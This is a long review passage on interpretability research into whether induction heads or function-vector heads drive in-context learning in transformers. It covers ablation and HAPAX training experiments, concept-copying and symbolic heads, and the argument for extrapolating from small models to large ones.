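Layer is another possible confounder, because heads in the middle of a model could matter more regardless of their type. Crosbie and Shutova control for this by matching layers. Yin and Steinhardt separately ablate random heads from chosen layers. Their main results are also evidence against this explanation, because induction heads are only slightly earlier in the model than FV heads. If being near the middle were enough, removing induction heads should also have done a lot of damage.

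### Dependence between heads and compensation

Induction heads might contribute to few-shot learning indirectly by supplying information that FV heads use. This is possible because induction heads are mostly in slightly earlier layers. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of one type of head depending on another. Disabling heads that encode which hidden pattern a sequence follows made the model's predictions much worse and its induction heads less accurate at attending to the right tokens. Disabling the same number of other heads had a much smaller effect on the predictions.

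An ordinary ablation captures such indirect effects because, unlike the pattern-preserving ablations of 2022, it lets later heads change their attention in response. If FV heads needed information from induction heads, removing the induction heads should have lowered few-shot accuracy, even with the FV heads intact. In the larger models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, removing induction heads lowered accuracy no more than removing random heads did. This is evidence that FV heads don't depend strongly on the induction heads they removed.

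The few-shot test by Kapl and colleagues provides weaker evidence because they replaced a head's output only at the last token of the prompt and during the answer. The induction heads kept working earlier in the prompt and could still have passed information about the examples to later layers. The FV score also measures a head's effect at the last token, so this choice of positions favours the FV heads, which act there, over any heads that help while the model processes the examples. For token loss, they replaced the outputs at every position, so part of the difference between the few-shot and token-loss results could be due to where they intervened.

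Compensation is harder to rule out. When we remove the induction heads, other heads may take over, or heads that normally oppose the right answer may have less influence. The model would then do almost as well as before, even though the induction heads contributed to its performance when it was intact. Bajaj and colleagues saw that removing heads can strengthen a behaviour, and Wang found groups of heads that mask each other's effects. Removing up to 20% of heads at once accounts for one induction head filling in for another, but not for substitutes that score low on induction.

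Yin and Steinhardt didn't test for compensation. It could explain their result only if models compensate well for lost induction heads but badly for lost FV heads, and if this difference grows with model size. That could be true, since matching repeated text is fairly simple and larger models have more spare heads that might do it. But even then, few-shot accuracy in a finished model wouldn't depend on the particular heads that pass the test for induction. Ablating heads in a finished model also can't show whether it needed induction heads while it was learning to do few-shot tasks. Testing that requires changing the training, for example by suppressing copying from the start.

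## Do few-shot abilities depend on induction heads forming first in training?

In the larger models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, ablating induction heads hardly reduced few-shot accuracy as long as the strongest FV heads were left intact. But a model might still need induction heads while it learns to use examples, even if it later relies on other heads. This claim is weaker than the 2022 hypothesis, and ablating heads in a trained model can't refute it. Testing it requires evidence from training, either records of when each kind of head appears or experiments that interfere with induction while the model learns.

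### The order in which the heads appear

Yin and Steinhardt measured induction and FV scores at eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models, which train for 143,000 steps. Induction heads appear at about step 1,000 (roughly 2 billion tokens), and their scores rise sharply, then level off or decline slightly. FV heads appear at about step 16,000 (roughly 34 billion tokens), and their scores rise slowly until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy starts to improve around when induction heads appear and also keeps rising.

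Accuracy therefore improves for about 15,000 steps before strong FV heads appear. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads contribute to the initial rise and FV heads to the later gains. The timing is consistent with this, although eight checkpoints give only a rough chronology. The FV score may also make FV heads appear to form later than they do, because it measures how much a head raises the probability of the correct answer. If a model early in training hasn't yet learned that Rome is the capital of Italy, a head that correctly signals "give the capital" will score close to zero.

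The training histories of individual heads are more suggestive of a dependence. Many heads that ended up as strong function vector (FV) heads had high induction scores early in training, some as high as those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from an FV head to an induction head.

The one-way change from induction heads to FV heads is weaker evidence than it seems, because the timing nearly guarantees it. No head can start as an FV head at step 1,000 if FV heads don't appear until step 16,000. An FV head could become an induction head only after that, when induction scores had already levelled off.

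### Precursors or mixed heads

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about these transitions. The first is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. Under this conjecture, the model learns the simple mechanism, builds the more complex one from it, and then largely stops using the simple one because the new one is better at few-shot tasks. This would explain why induction scores fall. It also fits the finding that removing induction heads with low FV scores from a finished model has little effect. However, some FV heads have low induction scores throughout training, and the conjecture doesn't explain how those form.

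The other conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with some other mechanism. A head that seems to change from an induction head into an FV head would then be doing both, and its induction score would fall because its attention would serve several purposes. This explains why the two scores are correlated. Yin and Steinhardt see a serious problem with it, because removing FV heads without high induction scores still greatly reduces few-shot accuracy. If few-shot accuracy depended on the combination, removing these heads should reduce it less.

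That objection doesn't settle the matter, because the "purer" FV heads are only those outside the top 2% by induction score. FV heads generally rank well above most other heads on that score, so a head can count as a pure FV head and still do some induction.

Even if FV heads develop from induction heads, as the precursor conjecture claims, they may not have to. Training may reuse induction heads because they already attend to the example answers in a few-shot prompt, as strong FV heads do. Without induction heads, training might build FV heads from something else. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether FV heads still develop.

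### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a close relative of that experiment. They left the architecture and the text alone and changed which tokens count towards the loss. Their method is called HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, the linguists' term for words that occur only once in a text. It drops the loss at every position where induction could have supplied the right token:

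drop position j if (token j − 1, token j) = (token i − 1, token i) for some earlier i

For example, suppose each word is one token and a passage contains "Mrs Dursley" twice. The second "Dursley" doesn't count towards the loss, because the same pair occurred earlier. If the passage continues with "Mrs Potter", "Potter" does count. A repeated word also counts if it follows a different word than before, because matching on the previous token wouldn't predict it. The model still reads all the tokens, but the loss is the average over only those that count.

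This rule removes the reward for copying and also trains the model *against* induction. When "Mrs" comes up again, the only continuations that count toward the loss are those where copying "Dursley" would be wrong, so HAPAX penalizes incorrect copies without ever rewarding correct ones.

Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model from scratch, each with 1 billion parameters and 128 heads. Both used the Pythia settings and started from the same random weights. Each trained on 41.7 billion tokens over 19,900 steps, but the HAPAX model's loss excluded 13.2 billion of them (31.7%). The run covers only the first 14% of a full Pythia run, but it extends past the point where Yin and Steinhardt saw FV heads appear.

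The researchers had first tried more direct ways to suppress induction heads. When they penalised the heads' attention pattern, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. When they reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3, a 160-million-parameter model developed three times as many induction heads as usual. Models apparently learn to copy in one way or another as long as copying lowers the loss.

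HAPAX suppressed induction much more effectively. At the end of training, accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens was 66% lower than in the ordinary model. Twelve of the ordinary model's heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, most of them in a sudden early spike, but only one HAPAX head did, and it developed gradually. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest scores, six lowered the probability of the token that induction would predict, compared with two in the ordinary model.

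### What the model could still do

If few-shot learning in general depended on strong induction heads forming first, the HAPAX model should have been bad at abstractive tasks. Şahin and colleagues tested it on 34 such tasks, with five examples per prompt.

Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance, and a model can answer correctly by repeating a label it has just seen. The researchers therefore ran each task again, using only examples whose answers differed from the correct one. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

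| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitalisation (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Whole sentences or passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
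| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

On the standard test, the HAPAX model was almost as accurate overall as the ordinary model, and it was 7 points more accurate when the answer was excluded from the examples. Both models started to improve on this second version at about the same time. FV heads still developed in the HAPAX model, and its accuracy on abstractive tasks still depended on them.

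By contrast, the HAPAX model did much worse on extractive tasks, where the answer has to be copied. Its accuracy at picking the first of five listed items was 17.1%, compared with 95.6% for the ordinary model. On average, the intervention did little damage to performance on tasks that didn't require copying.

### Is the second test fair to the ordinary model?

The gap between 22.1% and 15.1% probably exaggerates how well the HAPAX model learns tasks. Suppose a film review is positive and the only labels are "positive" and "negative". Excluding the right answer from the examples leaves all five labelled "negative". A model that has learned to avoid repetition will then lean towards "positive", whether or not it has used the review's content.

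The results on this task fit that explanation, since excluding the right answer shouldn't help a model that learns from the examples. When the researchers excluded it, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, but the HAPAX model's rose from 17.4% to 36.8%.

The standard test has the opposite bias, because models that are less likely to repeat labels score lower on it. This probably explains much of the drop from 39.2% to 9.4% on the three sentence-level tasks (sentiment, news topics and multiple-choice questions). Without these tasks, the averages in the standard test would be about 20.4% for HAPAX and 18.8% for the ordinary model.

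The most informative tasks have answers that rarely repeat, so excluding the answer makes almost no difference. The HAPAX model formed 78.2% of past tenses correctly, compared with 55.3% for the ordinary model, and 76.6% of plurals, compared with 63.9%. Some of this advantage may come from making fewer copying errors, but the results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that a model must develop strong induction heads before it can learn abstractive tasks.

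### The missing jump in the token-loss difference

Only the ordinary model showed the usual early jump in the token-loss difference. In two more pairs of training runs, the difference in the ordinary models peaked at 0.45 nats around step 1,600 and then stayed at about 0.42, close to the value from 2022. In the HAPAX models, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative.

The design nearly guarantees part of this result, since the measure includes tokens that the HAPAX model was never trained to predict. A more informative comparison uses only passages in which induction could correctly predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On these passages, the sudden jump disappeared even in the ordinary model, and the HAPAX model gained at least as much from context as the ordinary one. The jump therefore seems to come mostly from literal repetition, which supports the 2022 account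 of the jump but not its extension to other uses of context.

In the additional runs, abstractive accuracy with the answer excluded stayed below 3% until step 3,000 in both the ordinary and the HAPAX models, then rose in both. The ordinary models had formed induction heads well before that step, so their results alone would be consistent with induction as a precursor. But the HAPAX models improved on the same schedule without the phase change, so the phase change can't determine when accuracy starts to rise.

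### Controls and scale

Dropping almost a third of the training signal could weaken a model whichever tokens are involved. To check this, Şahin and colleagues trained another model, dropping the signal at the same number of positions in each passage but choosing them at random. After 5,000 steps, its accuracy on repeated random tokens was 93.5%, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX. The choice of positions therefore explains HAPAX's loss of copying. The control run ended at 5,000 steps, so it covers only the beginning of the period in which abstractive accuracy rises.

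The two additional pairs of runs used different random seeds and ran for 18,000 steps. They also used different hardware and numerical precision, so they aren't exact replications, but the pattern was the same. The ordinary models had eight and nine heads with prefix-matching scores above 0.8, compared with one and two under HAPAX.

A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 52.4 billion tokens, gave slightly stronger results. On the abstractive tasks, the HAPAX model scored 25.2% in the standard test, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary model. With the answer excluded, it scored 30.3%, compared with 18.4%. On the sentence-level tasks, the HAPAX model again did worse in the standard test, scoring 23.2% compared with the ordinary model's 41.2%.

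All of these models are weak. The ordinary 1-billion-parameter model gave the right antonym 0.7% of the time and the HAPAX model 2.2%, so neither could really do a task researchers often use to demonstrate function vectors. Abilities that appear only in larger models or after longer training might depend on induction in ways these experiments can't detect.

### How much induction was left

HAPAX weakens induction but doesn't eliminate it. The HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was about a seventh of the ordinary model's at step 5,000 and about a third by the end of training. A little induction might be enough to help FV heads begin to form.

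Some of what remains may come from the random starting weights. Şahin and colleagues chose an early layer with a strong previous-token head in the partly trained ordinary model and inserted that layer's output into the untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained model's later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Apparently, some heads tend slightly to match repeated tokens before any training, once they receive information about previous tokens. Previous-token heads also help with other tasks, such as joining the pieces of a word, so training can favor them even when copying doesn't help.

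The researchers also trained a stricter version that treats similar tokens as the same, such as "National" with and without a space before it. This dropped 52.5% of positions and reduced accuracy on repeated random tokens by 89%. Abstractive accuracy also fell, to 10.9% in the standard test and 12.8% with the answer excluded. This could mean that abstractive learning needs some induction after all, or equally that the model lost too much other training signal, as Şahin and colleagues believe. A control that drops 52.5% of positions at random would help distinguish between these explanations. Translation improved even under this version, to 7.9%.

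The HAPAX models may be a poor guide to ordinary ones. Removing the top two previous-token heads reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to nearly zero, while accuracy in the HAPAX models fell more gradually. Şahin and colleagues infer that the HAPAX models rely on more components. The ordinary model's few-shot ability depends heavily on previous-token heads, which form the first half of the induction circuit. But these heads have several uses, so the result doesn't show that the ability depends on induction heads. HAPAX therefore shows that a model can learn abstractive tasks with little literal induction, though ordinary models may still learn them in a way that involves it.

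### Why induction heads appear suddenly

Controlled studies suggest that induction heads form abruptly because their parts are of little use on their own. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) held chosen internal activations fixed throughout training to see how the rest of the circuit would develop. They identified three subcircuits whose interaction produces the phase change.

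Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out the dynamics mathematically for a very simple two-layer model. Its input is a list of N items, each followed by a label, and then one of the items again. The model has to give that item's label. Three numbers describe the induction circuit, and the model learns them in the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit uses them:

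1. The output layer learns to copy whatever the second attention layer retrieves. Before training, that layer returns an average of everything in the context. The right label makes up only about 1/N of this average, so learning to copy takes time proportional to N.
2. The second layer learns to match the final item with the item that came before each label. The untrained first layer passes on only a faint trace of that earlier item, so both the signal and its effect on the output are weak. This step takes time proportional to N².
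3. The first layer learns to attend to the previous token. The other two parts are now in place, so any improvement here immediately improves the answer, and this step is quick.

The loss therefore changes slowly for a long time and then drops. For long lists, doubling the number of pairs should make the whole process take about four times as long. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that only these three numbers can change and that the correct pair is always the last one.

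Context length has a different effect in natural text. In the equation that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to language models, doubling the length of each training sequence reduces the number of training steps before induction heads form by about 35%, although the model has read about 30% more tokens by then. They point out that longer sequences make the right earlier token harder to find, but also provide more tokens per step and more repeated pairs. In natural text, the last two effects seem to outweigh the first.

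Aoyama and colleagues also trained 60 small models on artificial text to find out how much repetition induction heads need. They varied how often a token recurs after an earlier pair (the frequency) and how often the same token then follows it again (the reliability). Induction heads formed only above a boundary of roughly:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

If 10% of tokens are such recurrences, the same continuation has to follow about 37% of the time; at 1%, it has to follow about 89% of the time. HAPAX leaves the repetition in the text but excludes from training every position where the same continuation follows, so the model trains on a reliability of zero. By this rule, induction heads shouldn't form at all, which is close to the result in the 1-billion-parameter models, where only one or two strong ones formed.

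## Does the claim hold if induction is defined more broadly than copying?

The HAPAX models learned abstractive tasks with little literal induction, but the 2022 hypothesis also covered fuzzy induction. Olsson and colleagues used copying to identify induction heads, then claimed that these heads also complete patterns of the form [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* and B\* merely resemble A and B. Most of the later ablation and training experiments targeted literal copying, so their results count against the fuzzy claim only if the same heads perform both kinds of induction.

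### The step from copying to fuzzy induction

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. In models with more than one layer, some heads copy repeated random tokens.
2. In large models, these same heads also match text by meaning or role, and complete it with something similar to what they find.
3. Most of what a model gains from context comes from completions of this kind.
4. So the heads that pass the random-token test produce most in-context learning.

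"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) states that "the very same heads" that copy also take on the broader role. It argues that the copying mechanism could also work on more abstract representations, such as one that "cheese" and "fromage" share. Redwood's replication slightly supported this, because even in two-layer models the part of the induction head that copies did some fuzzy matching between words with similar meanings.

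Olsson and colleagues say they couldn't yet prove that induction heads in general do fuzzy completion as well as literal copying. Their translation and template-matching heads show that one head can do both, but not whether the heads responsible for fuzzy completions usually copy random tokens too. A better test would first find the heads behind the fuzzy completions, then check whether they also copy literally.

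### Heads that copy whole words

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, ran a test of this kind on four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Many words take up several tokens. "Waxwing", for example, splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A literal induction head copies these tokens one at a time, and the researchers asked whether other heads carry the whole word at once.

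Their prompt contained some random tokens followed by a name, then the same random tokens again and the first token of the name. In a second version, they replaced the first half with unrelated tokens, so the model had nothing to copy from. They then took one head's output from the intact prompt, at the last random token before the name, and inserted it into the second version:

concept-copying score = P(second token of the name | head's output inserted) − P(second token of the name)

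At that position, a head that copies only the next token would help predict "w", so a head that helps predict "ax" presumably carries more of the word. The test for literal copying replaced the name with random tokens and measured the probability of the first random token.

The individual heads have tiny effects. The top concept-copying head in Llama 2 7B scored 0.0011, about a tenth of a percentage point, which was roughly ten times the next head's score. The ablations are therefore more convincing than the ranking. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words followed by a second list, which contained translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies of the words in the first.

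In Llama 2 7B, removing the top concept-copying heads made the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not at exact copying. Removing the top token-copying heads destroyed its ability to copy nonsense tokens but left translation largely intact. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, as we would expect if either group of heads can do it. The two other recent models behaved similarly, but the results of removing token-copying heads from Pythia 6.9B were less clear.

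With its top 32 token-copying heads removed, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence instead of repeating it word for word. Llama 3 8B, given a short Python loop to copy, wrote an equivalent one-line expression.

Most concept-copying heads don't also copy literally. Scores for the two kinds of copying were uncorrelated in Llama 3 8B and negatively correlated in the other three models, although each model had a few heads that ranked high on both. The 2022 random-token test was very unlikely to find the concept-copying heads, because random tokens rarely form words. The test also measures attention to the next token, while these heads tend to attend to the last token of the next word, where models usually store that word's meaning.

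This is strong evidence against the second step of the argument as a general rule, and it also changes what we can conclude from the later ablations. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest FV score by a large margin, so when Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads from Llama 2 7B but protected the strongest FV heads, they probably left much of the fuzzy copying in place. Their result is evidence against literal induction as the source of few-shot accuracy, but much weaker evidence against fuzzy induction.

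Concept-copying heads and FV heads still do different work, since the former mostly carry which word to express and the latter carry what to do with it. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of concept-copying heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama 2 7B then tended to give the Chinese word for "child". When they instead inserted the outputs of FV heads from one translation prompt into another, the model kept the original word but changed the output language.

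Some of OLMo's top concept-copying heads had high literal-copying scores earlier in training, which suggests that concept-copying heads may develop from literal-copying ones. The pattern was less clear in Pythia. Strong literal induction doesn't seem to be necessary, though, because Şahin and colleagues found that concept-copying heads still developed in their HAPAX model.

### Heads that bring up related words

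Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, broadened the term further. In a text that mentions a nice pen for writing, one of their "semantic induction heads" attends to "pen" and raises the probability of "writing", because the two are related. A copying head that attended to "pen" would raise the probability of "pen" itself.

They measured this with a relation index, which considers only tokens that have already appeared in the text:

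relation index = (rise in the related token's probability) / (total rise over all earlier tokens)

A token's "rise" is how far the head raises it above the average for earlier tokens, with negative values counted as zero. If a head raises "writing" 0.03 above the average and other tokens a total of 0.07 above it, the index is 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.3. In InternLM2-1.8B, which has 384 heads, the highest index values for links between subjects and verbs, and between verbs and objects, were close to 0.3. When an arbitrary token replaced the related one, they were below 0.1.

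The researchers also tested seven relations between entities, such as "part of" and "used for", after replacing the entities with single letters. The model has no stored connection between the letters, so it had to get the relation from the text. About 5 to 15 heads represented each relation.

To compare the heads with in-context learning, Ren and colleagues trained another model and saved it every 200 steps. Almost immediately, loss at later positions in the text began to fall relative to loss at earlier ones. From about step 400 (1.6 billion tokens), the model answered few-shot classification questions in the right format. It began to get the labels right after about 1,000 to 2,000 steps, and some semantic heads grew stronger over the same period. From step 1,000, the copying scores of some heads fell. They suggest this is because copying a label from an earlier example often gives the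 wrong answer.

They infer from timing alone that semantic induction heads play a crucial role in in-context learning. This evidence has the same weakness as the 2022 phase-change evidence, because many other abilities could develop over the same thousand steps. The definition also drops both halves of the literal test, since a semantic induction head doesn't have to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, and it raises the score of a word *other* than the one it attends to. Some of these heads may also pass the literal test, but the definition doesn't make that likely.

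### Heads that complete abstract patterns

The next word in "fox lamp fox, pen river pen, cup snow" should be "cup", because each group ends with the word it began with. Literal induction can't predict this from "cup" or "snow", since neither word appears earlier in the sequence. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied patterns like this one (ABA) and ABB in Llama 3 70B. Given two examples made of randomly chosen tokens, the model completed 95% of the patterns correctly.

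They describe three groups of heads, in order of depth:

- *Symbol abstraction heads* compare the items in an example and record each one's role, such as "same as the first item".
- *Symbolic induction heads* predict the role that should come next, based on the earlier examples.
- *Retrieval heads* find the token that has this role in the unfinished example, here "cup".

The researchers looked for heads that represent roles by using pairs of prompts such as "fox lamp fox" and "lamp fox fox". Both examples end in "fox", but under different rules, so moving a head's output from one prompt to the other shows whether that output carries the word's role and not just the word. When moved, the outputs of some middle-layer heads pushed the model towards the answer required by the rule of the prompt they came from. At the end of the prompt, these heads attended mainly to the last item of each earlier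 example.

This closely resembles induction, with roles in place of tokens. However, Yang and colleagues report that symbolic induction heads are distinct from standard induction heads, and Feucht and colleagues describe them as FV heads under another name. Researchers can therefore call much the same heads an alternative to induction in one paper and a form of induction in another, so the disagreement about FV heads and induction heads is partly about terminology.

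The "n-gram heads" that Akyürek and colleagues described in 2024, in work on formal languages, are much closer to the original idea. They match on several preceding tokens instead of one, which makes the match longer but no more abstract. When a random sequence repeats, the longer match repeats too, so we expect these heads to pass the literal test.

### From "Egypt:" to "Cairo"

Şahin and colleagues use the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" to illustrate an abstractive task. Literal induction promotes "Athens" and "Beijing". A head that matches by similarity promotes the same two wrong answers, because Egypt is a country, like Greece and China.

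The fuzzy formula doesn't explain how the model picks Cairo as Egypt's capital when the head finds "Athens". The formula allows an answer similar to Athens, but Rome and Lima are similar too, and "Athens" contains no information about Egypt's capital. Translating a passage is different because the word that the head finds largely determines the answer. If the head finds "fromage", for example, the model can translate it as "cheese".

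To get to "Cairo", the model has to keep only what the example answers have in common and combine it with what it knows about Egypt. Some made-up logits show how this could work in a vocabulary of five tokens:

| Token | From the examples: "a capital" | From the weights: "goes with Egypt" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Athens | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Beijing | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Nile | 0 | 4 | 4 |
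| pyramid | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The probability of the correct answer, "Cairo", is e^8 / (e^8 + 4e^4), or about 93%. If induction heads also perform literal induction, copying the example answers and adding 3 to the logits of "Athens" and "Beijing", that probability falls to about 56%.

Adding up two associations may be enough for capitals, but not for antonyms, where the model has to apply the relation itself to the new word.

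Only part of this is induction in the 2022 paper's sense, which is induction "over the context, rather than over the training data". Working out from two examples that the answer should be a capital is induction over the context, but knowing that Egypt's capital is Cairo comes from the training data. If we replace Egypt with an invented country, the model can't work out its capital from examples about other countries, however many there are. A literal induction head could supply the capital if the prompt had already stated it once.

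We can also tell the two apart by changing the item that the head finds. In fuzzy copying, a different item gives a different answer, as when Llama 2 switched to the Chinese word for "child". But if we replace the Greek and Chinese examples with "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo", the answer should still be "Cairo", because it depends on the relation that the examples share and not on the particular cities.

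### Three readings of the claim

"Induction heads produce most in-context learning" can therefore mean at least three things:

| Reading | What it predicts | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Literal: heads match and copy identical tokens | Context helps mainly where text repeats, and removing these heads removes most of the benefit | Most of the benefit remains without these heads, or appears where nothing repeats |
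| Fuzzy: the same heads also match and copy by similarity | Heads behind fuzzy completions pass the literal test, and the answer follows from the item they find | Other heads do this work, or most answers don't depend on the item found |
| Any use of an earlier pattern | Context improves predictions | Almost nothing |

Induction defined as literal copying doesn't explain few-shot learning in general, because it can't account for abstractive tasks. It better explains the token-loss difference, where the early jump seems to come mostly from repeated text.

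The fuzzy reading makes two claims. The first is that the same heads do both jobs, and the results on concept-copying heads are good evidence against it. The second, weaker claim is that models match by similarity and then copy what they find, whichever heads do it. This claim fits concept-copying heads, the translation head and the template-matching head, but not the capitals task. Feucht and colleagues tested lists of words, so their results don't show what share of in-context learning works this way.

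The stricter version of HAPAX partly tests the weaker claim, because it removes the reward for copying between similar tokens as well as identical ones. Şahin and colleagues measured this model's token-loss difference only in passages where neither kind of copying could supply the 50th or the 500th token, and the difference still rose during training. So models can learn to use context in ways that involve neither kind of copying.

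However, the method measures similarity by comparing tokens' vectors before the first layer, so it can miss similarities between words that are alike only in a particular sentence or that play the same role in a template. Fuzzy induction based on these more abstract similarities could explain some of the remaining gain.

Results on relations also complicate the fuzzy reading. If matching at a more abstract level drove few-shot answers, we might expect the heads with the most abstract representation of a relation to matter most. But these are mostly not the heads that drive the answers. Even among the top 100 heads of each kind, Opiełka and colleagues found only 6 in common in Llama 3.1 70B, though there were 39 in the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. (These heads represent relations such as "antonym", whereas the concept-copying heads carry the meanings of words.)

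### How broad can induction be?

The best argument for a broad reading is that the literal test was only a way of *finding* induction heads, and Olsson and colleagues said from the start that they were looking for something broader. The heads that researchers have found since then also all look back to where a similar pattern continued and bring something forward. Concept-copying heads attend to the word that should come next, symbolic induction heads attend to the final items of earlier examples, and strong FV heads attend to example answers.

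Defenders can also point out that the idea has been fruitful, since Yang and colleagues say induction heads inspired their hypothesis about symbolic induction. And some concept-copying heads and FV heads start out as literal induction heads. On this view, a model learns the simplest member of a family of heads first and then builds the others, so reserving the name for the first would be arbitrary.

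The broader definition seems right as a description of a family of mechanisms, but it doesn't support the claim that induction heads explain *most* in-context learning. If induction means any use of an earlier pattern, the claim is nearly true by definition, since a model can benefit from context only by using something in it. The claim would also no longer be about attention heads.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, show that the broadest definition of induction leaves the mechanism largely unspecified. They trained small transformers from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. The models developed symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction heads. Instead, later layers gradually rotated the vectors for the two query items, depending on the rule, until the correct one was in the position from which the model reads its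 output.

Researchers tested whether a model represents roles by swapping its average internal vector for one role with that for the other and counting how often the answer changed to fit the other rule. The share rose from almost zero with 200 training examples to 100% with 100,000. Networks made only of MLP layers showed the same signs of using roles. All these networks infer a rule from an earlier example and apply it to new items, so they count as cases of induction under the broadest definition. Induction heads can't explain every case under that definition, because the MLP-only networks have no attention heads.

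The broad reading must also be distinguishable from its rivals. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, which Crosbie and Shutova cite, proposes that a model does something equivalent to gradient descent within its activations while it reads the examples. Training uses gradient descent to adjust weights in small steps, each of which reduces the error. Suppose a prompt shows "1: 3, 2: 6, 3: 9" and then ends with "10:". A head that matches 10 to the most similar example, 3, copies "9" or perhaps mixes the earlier answers. A model that fits a rule to the examples, by gradient descent or otherwise, can answer "30".

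Olsson and colleagues discuss the worry that models might run an internal optimisation algorithm in context. They report that they saw no evidence of one and name induction heads as the primary mechanism instead, at least in small models. The broadest definition of induction would cover both mechanisms, since both use an earlier pattern, so the contrast between them would no longer make sense.

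## What does this case show about extending a mechanism from small models to large ones?

Olsson and colleagues traced and ablated induction heads only in small models, so they needed a reason to expect the same mechanism in large ones. Their sixth and last argument, from continuity, is that their measurements looked much the same at every size, so the mechanism is probably the same too. Later work suggests that the measurements could look alike even if the heads' importance changed with size.

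### The argument from continuity

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. In small transformers, induction heads produce most in-context learning.
2. All models with more than one layer look alike on the measurements. They go through the phase change, gain about the same amount from context, follow similar paths in the plot of their predictions and form induction heads.
3. If another mechanism took over in larger models, we should see some sign of the change, and there is none.
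4. So the simplest explanation is that the mechanism is the same at every size.

Olsson and colleagues describe the step from small to large models as an argument by analogy and a matter of judgment. They advise caution about extrapolating over many orders of magnitude, because large models often behave very differently from small ones. They cite Brown and colleagues, who found that arithmetic ability can change abruptly with model size while average loss improves predictably.

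How much the similarity should persuade us depends on what we would have seen if the mechanism were different:

odds after = odds before × P(similar curves | same mechanism) / P(similar curves | different mechanism)

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that we start with even odds that the mechanism is the same in small and large models, and that similar curves have a probability of 0.9 if it is. If similar curves have a probability of only 0.1 when the mechanism is different, seeing them raises the odds to 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. If they have a probability of 0.6 when it is different, the odds rise only to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The third premise is in effect that similar curves are unlikely when the mechanism is different.

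### How the premises hold up

The first premise is well supported for attention-only models but less so for ordinary ones. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing either induction heads or FV heads affected the token-loss difference little more than removing random heads. One of these models, Pythia 70M, has six layers, as many as the deepest small models Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. Although Olsson and colleagues used a different method, removing one head at a time and holding attention fixed, Yin and Steinhardt's finding makes the premise a less secure starting point for extrapolating to large models.

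The second premise is mostly true, but part of the similarity between model sizes has other explanations. The large models shared training settings that affect when induction heads form, and the token-loss difference cancels out the early advantage of larger models. The sizes also differed visibly in at least one way, since loss falls faster in larger models before the phase change and faster in smaller ones afterwards. Olsson and colleagues list this as a curiosity and take it as a sign that the phase change is an important transition.

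The third premise is the weakest. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction scores are fairly similar across model sizes, with a slightly higher maximum and a slightly lower average among the top 2% of heads in larger models. In the same models, the effect of removing induction heads on few-shot accuracy fell to the level of removing random heads, a change that the induction scores barely reflected.

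The token-loss difference can also stay the same across model sizes while its sources change. Suppose it is 0.40 nats in both a small model and a large one, but induction heads contribute 0.32 nats in the small model and 0.16 in the large one. They would then account for most of the difference only in the small model. Researchers would have to ablate heads in the large model to detect this.

Their measurements are better at detecting that a mechanism is missing altogether. Kaplan and colleagues found that one-layer transformers don't follow the same scaling laws as deeper ones, and Olsson and colleagues think this may be because one-layer models lack induction heads.

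### The alternative they named

The alternative that Olsson and colleagues found most compelling is that other heads working together across layers matter more in larger models. This assumes that these heads also form during the phase change.

Other specialised heads do form around that time. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked several kinds of head through the training of Pythia models. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Successor heads, which see an item such as "Thursday" and promote the next one, appeared around the same time. Heads that copy a name from earlier in the sentence appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. The timing was similar across model sizes, so these heads don't require a large model.

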